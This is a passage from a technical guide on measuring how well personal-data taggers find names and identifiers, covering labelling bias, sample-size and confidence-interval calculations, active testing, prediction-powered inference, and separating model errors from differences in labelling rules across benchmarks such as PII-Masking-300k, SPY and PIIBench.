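A review can also be one-sided if it corrects only one kind of disagreement between the model and the benchmark. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a language model examined the spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not. The language model judged about 10,000 of them to be genuine personal data, and excluding them from the scoring raised token precision from 0.940 to 0.968. OpenAI tried the reverse check, on spans that only the benchmark had marked, but dropped it because the language model agreed with human reviewers only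 85% of the time. The corrections may well be right, since people checked 100 and agreed with all of them. But nobody looked for personal data that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed, and recall barely changed, from 0.980 to 0.981.

Having people correct the tagger's output, instead of labelling from scratch, also inflates its score. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured by how much. They ran two part-of-speech taggers trained on web text on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one trained student labelled the words from scratch and a second student reviewed those labels. Two more students each reviewed the output of one tagger, without knowing where it came from. This produced three sets of gold labels, and each tagger's accuracy depended on which set the researchers used:

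| Tagger | Labels from scratch | Turbo's output, corrected | Stanford's output, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 95.32% | 97.62% | 96.43% |
| Stanford | 95.59% | 96.64% | 97.76% |

Each tagger appeared to make about half as many errors when the gold labels started from its own output. Starting from the other tagger's output still raised the score by about a point, so using a rival's tagger for the first draft does not solve the problem. Part of the gain could come from human slips in the labels made from scratch. Where the versions differed, though, a student who had not worked on the sentence preferred the human labels to the corrected Turbo output in 64% of cases. (For Stanford the figure was 57%, which could be chance.)

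The effect may be stronger for names. Berzak and colleagues made their reviewers approve or change the tag of every word, but when a tagger misses a name, reviewers have no tag to approve. Correcting a tagger's output is still a reasonable way to make training data cheaply. For a test set, people should finish labelling before they see the tagger's labels. At least two people should label some of the documents independently, because they may disagree about what counts as an item.

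Part of the sample also has to stay out of tuning. If developers look at the misses, add a rule for each and run the test again, the new score mostly shows that the rules work on the documents they were written from. The organisation should split the sample at random before anyone reads it, keeping all of one patient's documents in the same part. Developers can use one part as they like, while the other stays locked until the final test. If the score drops sharply on a fresh sample from the same period, someone has probably tuned the system on the test documents.

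### When few people may read the text, or none exists yet

Privacy rules may stop the developers, or anyone outside a small team, from reading the documents. Staff who already handle the records can then label the sample on the organisation's own systems. The tagger runs on the same systems, and the organisation shares only the counts of found, missed and wrongly marked items. To explain the misses, staff can invent examples with the same features, such as a two-letter surname in a table of medications.

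Redacting the sample with the tagger before outsiders label it is a bad shortcut, because the outsiders would see any names the tagger missed and could not tell whether it had masked the right words.

Sometimes nobody may read part of the text, as with sealed court files. If that part holds a share $w$ of the true items, and recall on the rest is $R_a$, overall recall lies somewhere in the range

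$$(1-w)\,R_a\;\le\;R\;\le\;(1-w)\,R_a+w$$

If recall is 95% on the readable documents and a tenth of the items are in closed ones, overall recall is between 85.5% and 95.5%. The true share of items in closed documents, $w$, is unknown, but those documents' share of all words is a rough substitute. Reporting only the 95% means assuming that the closed documents resemble the readable ones, which is doubtful if someone closed them because of what they contain.

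A new service may have no text of its own, and the nearest substitute is usually text from a similar service, such as e-mails to the old support desk or letters from another hospital. Two or three substitutes are better than one, because the spread between their scores gives a weak indication of how far off the real figure might be. Invented text, like Zafar and Nowaczyk's irregular examples, helps to find failures but can't give an overall recall, because its writers also decide how often each kind of item occurs. It makes more sense to report recall separately for each kind of text and combine the figures once the real proportions are known. The service can then start as a pilot in which people still read every document, and a random sample from those first weeks becomes the test set. Text also changes after release, so the service will need new samples later.

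### How many items to label

To estimate a recall of about $p$ to within $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, the sample needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

true items. For a recall near 95% and a margin of two points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or 457 after rounding up. A margin of one point takes 1,825, because halving the margin always quadruples the number. A tester who wants two points for each of ten types of item needs about 457 of each.

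These are counts of true items, not of tokens or documents. A document with no true items adds nothing to the estimate of recall. Meldau and colleagues found 179 name tokens in 5,042 reports of side effects. At that rate, collecting 457 would require reading nearly 12,900 reports.

The formula breaks down when the tagger misses nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the tester can ask how high the miss rate $q$ could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

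$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the tagger misses none of 300 items, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. If it misses one, the same bound requires about 475 items. A tagger that misses one item in 200 has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a miss, so an organisation that requires zero misses should expect to reject some taggers whose true miss rate is below 1%.

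### Why items from one document count for less

Both calculations assume that the items are independent. Names in the same document rarely are, because misses cluster, so a second mention adds little information. The design effect measures this loss:

$$D=1+(m-1)\,r,\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per document and $r$ is the correlation between the results for two items in the same document. If $r$ is 0, grouping items by document doesn't reduce the effective sample size. If $r$ is 1, the tagger finds either all the items in a document or none, so ten mentions in one document provide only as much information as one.

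The correlation can be considerable. Take again the tagger that finds 99.5% of mentions for nine tenths of people and 54.5% for the rest, and suppose each person has one document with ten mentions. Overall recall is 95%. The correlation is the variance in recall between people divided by the variance of a single result:

$$r=\frac{0.9\times 0.045^2+0.1\times 0.405^2}{0.95\times 0.05}\approx 0.384,\qquad D\approx 1+9\times 0.384\approx 4.45$$

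A sample of 457 mentions is then only as precise as about 103 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.2 points instead of two. Reducing it to two points takes about 2,035 mentions, from just over 200 documents. If the tester labelled one mention in each document, 457 documents would be enough. Which approach takes less work depends on whether the tester spends more time opening and reading documents or marking the names.

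Repeated mentions weaken a result with no misses even more. Suppose the 300 items without a miss are mentions of 30 people, and the tagger either always finds a given person's name or always misses it. The bound on the miss rate is then $1-0.05^{1/30}$, about 9.5% instead of 1%.

Nobody knows $r$ in advance, and real documents vary in length, which usually makes the loss worse than the average $m$ suggests. Resampling whole documents takes care of both. A program draws documents from the labelled sample with replacement until it has as many as before, recomputes recall, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single names instead would bring back the margin that is too small. (Resampling can't rescue a clean result, since every resample would also have no misses.)

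### Estimating the misses among unflagged documents

When names are rare, the misses are scattered thinly through a mass of documents that the tagger did not flag. Suppose an organisation runs a tagger on 100,000 documents and the tagger flags 10,000, of which 9,000 truly contain a name. Take the 9,000 as known for now. People then read a random 2,000 of the 90,000 unflagged documents and find a missed name in ten of them. The estimates are

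$$\text{missed documents}=90{,}000\times\frac{10}{2{,}000}=450,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+450}=95.2\%$$

The estimate of 450 is based on ten documents, so it is very uncertain. The Wilson interval, which suits proportions close to zero, puts the share of unflagged documents with missed names between 0.27% and 0.92%, which means 245 to 826 missed documents and a recall of roughly 92 to 97%. The usual normal interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give a recall of 92.5 to 98.1%. This is too favourable to the tagger because it treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, when the true number of misses could be further above 450 than below it.

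Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, simulated such searches and found that nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. Webber recommends a beta-binomial interval, which reached 95%. This method adds half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to the sample counts in each group, uses those counts to simulate many possible totals of relevant documents, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting recalls. On the example above, it gives nearly the same range as the Wilson interval.

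Small samples can be badly misleading. If people had read 200 unflagged documents instead of 2,000, they would have had a 37% chance of finding no missed names and estimating recall at 100%. Webber notes that this rewards people for reading less when they test their own systems. A reported recall of 100% means little without an interval and the number of unflagged documents that people read.

In practice, the 9,000 is also an estimate, but its error affects recall much less. If people check 500 flagged documents and find names in 450, the true total probably lies between about 8,740 and 9,260. Over that range, recall only moves from 95.1% to 95.4%, so most of the documents people read should be unflagged. Webber found that using 80% of the labels on unflagged documents kept the recall interval close to its narrowest in a range of conditions, though it leaves precision less certain.

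The 95.2% is also recall per document, so a document counts as found even if the tagger caught one name in it and missed three others. For redaction, reviewers have to check the flagged documents for missed names and count any document that has one as a failure.

### Choosing documents where errors are likely

The two-group estimate is a simple case of importance weighting. Each unflagged document had a 1 in 45 chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for 45. More generally, if document $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$, and $\ell_i$ is the number of errors in it, the average number of errors per document over all $N$ documents is estimated by

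$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

This works for any set of probabilities, as long as the tester records them and none is zero. To estimate recall, the tester applies the same weights to found and missed items, then divides the weighted count of found items by the weighted count of both. Leaving out the weights can change the estimate a great deal. In the example, a tester who labelled 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged documents and pooled them without weights would count about 1,800 items found and ten missed, a recall of 99.4%.

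Active testing uses this freedom to read more of the documents where errors are likely. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, show that the ideal is to sample each input in proportion to the model's error on it. Nobody knows that error before labelling, so a second model, the surrogate, estimates it. When the score is accuracy, the chance of drawing input $i$ is proportional to the surrogate's probability that the model's answer $\hat y_i$ is wrong:

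$$q(i)\;\propto\;1-\pi(y=\hat y_i\mid x_i)$$

Difficult inputs are then overrepresented, and a plain average would make the model look worse than it is. Active testing corrects this by weighting the loss at each step $m$ of $M$:

$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\left(\frac{u_m}{q(i_m)}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is each remaining input's chance of selection in a uniformly random draw. If $q$ equals $u_m$ at every draw, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary average. When $M$ is much smaller than $N$, an input with twice the average chance of selection gets about half the weight.

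On image recognition, this method matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on simpler datasets and about half on a harder one. It did worse than random sampling when Kossen and colleagues chose inputs using a network's own uncertainty, because the network was confident about some of its mistakes. The same could happen with a tagger. If it gives a very low probability to "So" being a surname, a sample chosen by its own confidence will rarely include the places where it misses that name, and any such miss that is sampled will carry an enormous weight. Kossen and colleagues advise using a different model as the surrogate, and they give every input a minimum chance of selection.

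Results on text are mixed. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested the method on classifying short texts, for example by sentiment or as hate speech. The error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, even though they never retrained the surrogate and it could be a tenth the size of the model under test. Their 95% intervals for the size of that error contained the true value only 88% of the time. Active testing did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong gold labels. A wrong label can make the model appear wrong on an easy text. Easy texts have a small chance of being sampled and therefore a large weight, so careful labelling matters even more here than in a random sample.

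Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method to models that write out answers to exam-style questions. It did no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They blame the weights: the surrogate was often confident where the model under test was not, and a few such cases dominated the estimate. They therefore sorted the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers varied, and drew at random within each group. The best split of a fixed number of labels is Neyman allocation, an old rule from survey sampling:

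$$m_h\;\propto\;N_h\,\sigma_h$$

where $N_h$ is the size of group $h$ and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of the errors in it. Liu and colleagues approximated $\sigma_h$ from the surrogate's answers and saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Their version is cautious. They add 0.75 to a term that never exceeds 0.5, so apart from rounding they never sample one group more than 1.67 times as heavily as another. This limits the savings, but it also limits the damage when the surrogate is wrong.

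These experiments scored one answer per text, but a document can contain several names, so the savings may not carry over to taggers. Sampling in groups is still the safer choice for a first test, and it needs only a spreadsheet. Suppose a second tagger flags 9,000 of the 90,000 documents that the first one left unflagged. Of the 450 documents with missed names, 360 are in this flagged group and 90 are among the other 81,000. Neyman allocation would draw about 790 of the 2,000 sampled documents from the flagged group and 1,210 from the rest. This would reduce the margin of error on the number of documents with missed names from about ±278 to ±196. Without the second tagger, reaching the same margin would take a sample of about 4,050 documents.

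### Prediction-powered inference

A second model can also help after the sampling is done, by guessing the answers for the documents that nobody labelled. Trusting those guesses outright would build the second model's mistakes into the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labelled documents to measure the mistakes and subtract them. Let $Y_i$ be the true value for labelled document $i$, here 1 if it contains a missed name and 0 if not, and let $f$ be the second model's guess. With $n$ labelled documents and $N$ unlabelled ones, marked with a tilde,

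$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big),\qquad \text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The margin is small when the guesses are usually right, because the differences $f-Y$ then vary little. Survey statisticians have long known the first formula as the difference estimator. A later version, PPI++, lets the data decide how far to rely on the guesses:

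$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\widehat{\text{Cov}}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\widehat{\text{Var}}(f)}$$

where $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average guesses on the unlabelled and labelled documents. With $\lambda=1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the guesses.

In the earlier example, people read 2,000 unflagged documents and found ten missed names. Suppose a language model also checks these documents and reports missed names in 13, correctly in eight of them. It also reports missed names in 616 (0.7%) of the 88,000 documents that no person read.

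| Method | Estimated missed documents | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 450 | ±278 |
| Language model's rate, uncorrected | 630 | none that is valid |
| Prediction-powered inference | 495 | ±238 |
| PPI++ | 477 | ±201 |

With PPI++, the 2,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 3,800 labels would without it. But all these margins use the normal approximation, which is unreliable with only ten misses, as it was for the two-group estimate.

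The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled documents come from the same distribution. This holds if people labelled a random subset, and fails if they labelled last year's letters and ran the language model on this year's. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the basic formula to some kinds of shift. The method also assumes that nobody used the labelled documents to develop the language model. Improving the prompt until the model's labels agree with the human ones breaks this assumption, because the model will then make fewer mistakes on those documents than on the rest.

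The original estimate is right on average even if the second model is inaccurate, but a poor model widens the margin. PPI++ was meant to remove that risk, and its developers wrote that it always improves on using labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only with many labels, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of how much to trust the guesses. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between guesses and true labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. The correlation in the example is 0.70, far above the threshold for 2,000 labels, but it depends on only eight documents where the person and the language model agreed that a name had been missed.

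Mani and colleagues also found that the usual PPI++ intervals tend to be too narrow, because the same labels are used both to set $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate. To correct this, they split the labelled documents in half, use each half to set $\lambda$ for the other, and average the two results. With 50 labels, this raises the correlation needed from 0.14 to 0.21.

*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) used the method to estimate how well search engines rank documents. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning a study. The accuracy of a planned sample size still depends on the guess about the second model's quality, so it makes sense to label a small pilot sample first. If the language model finds few of the misses that people find in the pilot, the money will probably be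 better spent on more human labels.

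## Telling model errors from differences in labelling rules

A tagger can score worse on a new test because it makes more mistakes on the new text, or because the people who labelled that text followed different rules. Separating the two causes takes one extra measurement: the tagger's score on the new text under the old rules. Write $F(S,g_S)$ for its score on source text $S$ under the source's rules $g_S$, and $F(T,g_T)$ for its score on new text $T$ under the new rules. Then

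$$F(S,g_S)-F(T,g_T)=\underbrace{F(S,g_S)-F(T,g_S)}_{\text{change of text}}+\underbrace{F(T,g_S)-F(T,g_T)}_{\text{change of rules}}$$

Suppose a tagger that finds people's names has an F1 of 0.95 on its own test set. A company's support e-mails contain the names of 100 customers and 100 employees, and the tagger marks 90 of each, plus 20 other words. If the gold labels include everyone, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. If the company only wants its customers' names hidden, the 90 employees count as false positives. Precision drops to 0.45 and F1 to 0.60, while recall stays at 0.90. Of the 35 points of F1 lost, five come from the change in text and 30 from the change in labelling rules.

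### The same output under two sets of labels

The effect of labelling rules is easiest to see when the text and the tagger's output stay fixed. Hsu and Berlin wrote a definition for each of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel two synthetic benchmarks using these definitions. In five categories of the AI4Privacy benchmark (credit card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers), 59–86% of the texts that contain the identifier according to at least one set of labels do so only according to the original labels.

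Many of these texts give no clue to what the number is. In one, the original labels mark "YV9022888" as a passport number, although the sentence only reminds someone to bring it. Hsu and Berlin searched the texts for words that name the category, such as "passport". These words appeared in 54.2% of the texts that both sets of labels mark as positive, but in 0.24% of the texts that only the original labels mark as positive.

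They then scored the same detections against both sets of labels. The table shows recall for two of the detectors. The last row comes from the other benchmark, Nemotron-PII.

| Identifier | Cisco, new labels | Cisco, original labels | NVIDIA GLiNER, new labels | NVIDIA GLiNER, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Credit card number | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.685 | 0.573 |
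| Tax number | 0.854 | 0.394 | 0.637 | 0.243 |
| Social security number | 0.923 | 0.237 | 0.494 | 0.126 |
| IP address | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.721 | 0.995 |

Cisco's detector has a recall on social security numbers that differs by 69 points between the original and new labels, although the text and the detector's output are the same. The labelling rules also affect how tools compare. On IP addresses, Cisco's and NVIDIA's detectors are almost equal under the original labels but 27 points apart under the new ones, which also count IP addresses inside web addresses. NVIDIA's detector was trained on Nemotron-PII, whose original labels leave those out.

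The new labels may also contain errors. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge 50 disputed texts from each of the five categories. One model agreed with the new labels in 68% of cases and the other in 72%, so the detector's true recall remains quite uncertain. Of every 100 social security numbers in the original labels, Cisco's detector found about 24. If the new labels keep all 24, they keep about 26 of the 100 in total. If 30% of the other 74 are also genuine, recall is about 49%, roughly midway between the two published figures. To find the true recall, people would have to read a sample of the disputed numbers.

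### A procedure for separating the causes

The first step is to finish a written labelling rule before anyone sees the tagger's output. Hsu and Berlin's definition of a credit card number is a useful example. It covers what counts (the last four digits do if the text calls them a card number, but the security code doesn't), how much evidence the text must contain, where the span ends, and how to handle awkward cases, such as a number that fails the standard validity check.

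Testers then make a table that maps each label in one set to its counterparts in the other. A label often has no single counterpart. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) maps the "address" label of one corpus to any of locality, postal code or street address. If a corpus never labels a type, Graehl leaves that type out of the scoring, since a tagger that finds a job title in a corpus without job title labels hasn't made a mistake. Testers should publish these exclusions, because leaving out a difficult type can hide a real weakness.

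A careless mapping between two sets of labels can make a scorer count correct predictions as errors. To test Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, de Bourcy and colleagues mapped the benchmark's labels for cities and postcodes to the model's category for private addresses. The model's definition of that category covers only a specific location or address associated with a private person. If the model follows that definition and leaves a lone city name unmarked, the scorer counts a miss. The model's recall of 0.980 suggests this seldom happened, but it could matter much more on another corpus.

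The same output should then be scored with and without types, and with exact and loose boundaries. In Graehl's example, Gemma, a language model, marked "Amara Bell" as one name, while the reference labels had "Amara" and "Bell" as two. Over 61 documents, Gemma's F1 was 78.0% on exact spans and 97.2% on characters, so most of the apparent errors were disagreements about how to divide the text. If the score rises mainly when types are ignored, the type mapping should be checked. If it stays low even on characters, the tagger and the annotators are marking different stretches of text, and someone has to read them.

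Loose scoring can also hide real errors, for example when joining neighbouring spans merges two people's names into one. Looser scores help locate a disagreement, but they can't show whether the model or the reference label is right.

For that, reviewers need a random sample of disagreements in both directions. They should see each span in its document without knowing whether the tagger or the gold labels marked it, and decide whether it is an item under the tagger's own rule. Suppose the tagger and the gold labels agree on 600 spans. The tagger marks 300 others, and the gold labels contain 120 that the tagger missed. Reviewers read 100 from each group of disagreements:

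| | Total | Items under the tagger's rule | Not items under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked only by the tagger | 300 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Marked only in the gold labels | 120 | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Scored against the existing gold labels, the tagger has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. Scored under its own labelling rule, it has about 810 correct detections, 90 false alarms and 90 misses, so all three scores are 0.90. The 16-point difference in F1 comes from the change of rules and any mistakes in the gold labels. To separate these two causes, reviewers can record whether each gold label they reject follows the new rule or is a mistake.

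Reviewing only the disagreements biases the results in the tagger's favour, because every correction raises its score. Each one removes either a false alarm that was really a correct detection or a miss caused by a wrong gold label. This review also does not reveal spans that the tagger and the gold labels both marked wrongly, or items that both overlooked. Reviewers should therefore also check some of the 600 agreed spans and read some passages where neither marked anything.

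Agreement between annotators limits what a model's score can show. In the Text Anonymization Benchmark, several people labelled the same 274 court cases, and Graehl calculates that pairs of them agreed with an F1 of 82.6% on exact spans and types. A tagger that scores 80% against one of them may be doing about as well as a second person would. However, two people who learned the same rules can agree almost perfectly with each other and still disagree with another project's labels. Annotators have to apply both projects' rules to the same documents to measure that difference. Liu and Ritter did something similar when they mixed 1996 articles into their labelling of 2020 news. Their labels for the 1996 articles had an F1 of 95.46 against the original ones, which is good evidence that the rules had hardly changed.

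### Privacy Filter on SPY

Privacy Filter's token F1 was 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k and 0.545 on SPY, a set of legal and medical questions with labels only on the author's own data. De Bourcy and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on increasing shares of SPY's training data. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Share of training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 1,000 gold tokens | Misses per 1,000 gold tokens |
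|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 | 1,125 | 205 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 110 | 129 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 37 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 17 | 18 |

With 1% of the data, false alarms fell by 90% and misses by only 37%. This fits the idea that the model could already recognise personal data and mainly had to learn whose data to leave alone. Learning to recognise new kinds of name or number would probably have taken more examples.

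The scores before fine-tuning put a rough limit on how much this rule could explain. If every false alarm were genuine personal data about someone else, and the model found the same share of other people's data as of the author's, its precision under its own rules would be 1 and its recall 0.795, for an F1 of 0.886. The rule about whose data counts would then account for 34 of the 41.5 points between the two benchmarks, and missed items would account for the other seven. But a model that marked more than a thousand ordinary words for every 1,000 gold tokens could have the same precision and recall.

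Fine-tuning can't settle the question, because the same examples teach the model several things at once. SPY is synthetic, so its texts may share phrases and layouts that make the author's details easy to pick out. A model might learn to mark a name after "my name is" without learning anything general about authorship. The examples also contain SPY's unusual account numbers, which probably explains some of the gain in recall. (The scores are validation results from the best training epoch, so they may be slightly too high as well.)

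It would take little work to test this directly by having people label everyone's personal data in a few hundred SPY texts, then scoring the original model against those labels. If precision rose to about 0.9, most of the false alarms would be due to the difference in labelling rules. If it stayed near 0.4, the model would be marking things that are nobody's personal data. De Bourcy and colleagues report no such test.

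### A tagger on new court judgments

Graehl's own tagger showed a similar drop. An earlier version scored 86.4% on 746 development documents, most of them clinical and the rest court cases. On 200 passages from 20 new judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, its F1 was 42.5%, half of Graehl's target of 85%, even though the training data already included cases from that court. Both scores count a prediction as correct only if it has the exact span and the right type.

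The older court cases and the new judgments differed in how they were labelled as well as in their text. The older cases came from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, and Graehl had converted their labels to the tagger's 29 types. The new judgments were labelled directly with those types, were more recent, and came from every section of the court. Graehl suspected that mismatched labels contributed most, followed by the type of document and too little training data, but did not test these explanations separately.

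In a later comparison, Graehl ran this tagger and a newer one on the same 374 sentences in 20 languages, mostly general web text, and scored only the 29 types the taggers share. The older tagger had an F1 of 52.5% on exact spans and types and 76.6% on characters. Disagreements about types and boundaries therefore explain part of the low score, but the tagger still differed considerably from the gold labels on characters. The newer tagger scored 73.2% and 91.6%. Its advantage could come from its more varied training text, or from the fact that language models labelled both that text and the test sentences under closely related instructions.

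Another of Graehl's experiments suggests that labelling rules matter even when the scorer ignores types. Adding human-labelled corpora to the training data raised F1 by ten points on test sets with human labels but made almost no difference on text labelled by language models. This may be because people and language models mark different things. However, the human-labelled test sets came from the same corpora as the added training data, so the gain could also be due to the test text being more similar to the training text.

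To separate the causes on the court judgments, someone could label a few of the older cases in the 29 types without the conversion. The new text would be the problem if the tagger still scored about 86% on them, and the labels would be the problem if its score fell to near 42%.

### PIIBench and scores below 0.14

In *PIIBench*, Jha (2026) merged ten public datasets into one benchmark with 48 types of item and tested eight published systems on 1,398 records. The best, Presidio, had an F1 of 0.139, and the worst 0.041. Jha concludes that each system works only in the domain it came from, but the details suggest that differences in labelling explain much of the result.

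Some of the difference comes from coverage. Of the 3,383 items in the test, 873 are financial figures from company filings, such as revenue, which only one of the systems was built to find. A system that found every other item and made no mistakes would have a recall of 74% and an F1 of 0.85, so missing the financial items alone can't explain an F1 of 0.14.

The merged labels create other problems. Jha maps gender, age, height and eye colour to the type for people, so a name recogniser that leaves someone's height unmarked is counted as missing a "person". Depending on the source, names are labelled "person" or "name", and companies "organisation" or "company". A card's security code and the name of its issuer both count as credit card items. Some sources also label first names and surnames separately, so a tool that marks a full name as one span may get no credit for it.

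The strongest evidence comes from the systems tested on data like their own. Piiranha, a personal-data detector, was trained on a dataset that supplies about 23% of the PIIBench records, yet its overall recall was under 4%. The financial system was trained on the company filings, but its recall of 2.1% means it found about 72 items. Even if all of those were financial, it found only 8% of the 873 financial items. A change of domain can't explain such low recall on a system's own kind of text. More likely causes are how Jha mapped the labels and aligned the systems' spans with the benchmark's tokens, though nobody has reviewed a sample of the disagreements to confirm this.

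Jha planned to measure agreement between annotators but had not yet done so. Until someone does, the 0.14 figure measures how poorly these systems' output matches the merged labels, and is a poor guide to how much personal data they would miss in a particular company's documents.

### Correcting the gold labels

Gold labels can also be wrong under the dataset's own rules. OpenAI found many such mistakes in PII-Masking-300k and corrected some of them in two stages. It first used fixed rules to remove labels from placeholders such as "Unknown" and resolve clear conflicts between categories. The token F1 that de Bourcy and colleagues call the baseline, 0.960, already includes this clean-up. In the second stage, the language model reviewed Privacy Filter's extra detections, which raised token F1 to 0.974 and span F1 from 0.926 to 0.942.

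Precision and recall imply about 63 false alarms per 1,000 gold tokens before the review and 32 after it, so about half no longer counted as errors. On CredData, a collection of computer code with passwords left in it, the same procedure raised precision only from 0.747 to 0.750, so the reviewing model did not simply approve whatever Privacy Filter had marked.

Precision and recall now follow different standards, because OpenAI corrected for the extra detections but not for the misses. Some of those misses are probably mistakes in the benchmark, so the true recall could be higher than 0.981. It could also be lower, if the benchmark and the model overlooked the same items. The corrected labels are also unsuitable for comparing Privacy Filter with a rival, because the rival's extra detections have not been reviewed and would still count as errors.

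Reiss, Xu and colleagues used a fairer method in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (2020). They looked for places where many models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold labels, whether the models had marked something extra or left something out. They chose weaker models because the best ones had learned to reproduce the corpus too closely. One person reviewed each flagged label and another checked the decision.

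The reviewers found that 850 of 3,182 flagged labels were wrong, and they noticed another 470 mistakes nearby. Together, these 1,320 mistakes are nearly 4% of the corpus's 35,089 labels. The test set had 421 mistakes among its 5,648 labels, about as many as the best models made on it at the time. Almost half of the mistakes in the corpus gave a name the wrong type, such as labelling the city of Antwerp as an organisation. Others cut a name short or marked an ordinary word, like "Wednesday". The corpus probably contains more mistakes, since the reviewers stopped working through a list once fewer than a fifth of the flagged labels were wrong.

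Correcting the test set lowered the F1 of the 16 systems from the original 2003 competition by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Reiss and colleagues say that the ranking did not change, but their printed scores show a few swaps in the middle, with one system dropping from eighth to tenth. Labelling mistakes on this scale could explain RoBERTa-large's gain of 0.6 points on the 2020 news, but not the recurrent BiLSTM-CRF's loss of 18 points.

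Consistent labels in training and testing mattered somewhat more. On the corrected test set, Flair scored 92.6 when trained on the original labels and 94.0 when trained on the corrected ones. Even this gain is small compared with the drops in score on SPY and the court judgments. A different labelling rule changes the answer in the same direction every time it applies, so its effects don't partly cancel out as those of scattered mistakes do.

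### When a mismatch is still a failure

The cause of a missed label makes no difference when a user is deciding whether to use a tool. If a hospital needs a nurse's name hidden and the tool leaves it in the text, the nurse is exposed whether the model failed to recognise the name or followed a rule that excludes staff. The relevant score is the one under the hospital's own rules, which counts the miss as an error even if the developer's definition is narrower.

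The objection is weaker when the user doesn't share the benchmark's labelling rules. Privacy Filter's 0.545 on SPY is a serious concern for a service that wants to hide only the author's details, but a service that wants to hide everyone's might count most of the false alarms as correct. PIIBench labels a person's height as a name, which hardly any user needs, so a low score on it is weak evidence that a model would fail real users.

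The right fix also depends on the cause of the error. If a tool doesn't recognise unusual surnames, it needs training text that contains them. If it recognises names but labels them by the wrong rule, a few relabelled examples may be enough. Privacy Filter's users can't change its rules with a setting, so they have to fine-tune it or process its output further.

Rules that are too broad are usually easier to fix than rules that are too narrow. The company with the support e-mails could compare each detected name with its staff list and restore the employees' names, but a filter cannot recover a customer's name that the tagger never marked. Hsu and Berlin similarly argue for detecting identifiers broadly and letting each application decide which ones matter. Filtering works less well when the decision depends on context. To keep only the author's data in SPY, a filter would have to work out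 who wrote the text, which is the difficult part of the task.

Graehl suggests another fix for cases where the rule depends on a person's role. If a hospital must hide patients' names but keep clinicians', developers can give the two roles separate labels and bias the tagger towards the patient label. This raises recall for the names that the law protects without masking more of everything else.

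A seller can also excuse any miss by calling it a difference in labelling rules. The buyer should accept that explanation only if a rule written before the test clearly excludes the item. Even then, the item still counts as a miss under the buyer's own rules.

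## Estimating accuracy without labels from the deployment text

Labelling deployment text takes time, so a team may have to choose between two taggers, or decide which of six hospitals to send its annotators to first, before any of that text is labelled. It will still have benchmark scores, plenty of unlabelled text and the taggers' output on that text, and researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from these. Each method relies on an assumption about how the new text differs from the old, and unlabelled text alone can't confirm that assumption.

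### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the error on new text can be. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a token belongs to a name. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of models that a training method could produce, and $h$ one of them. Then

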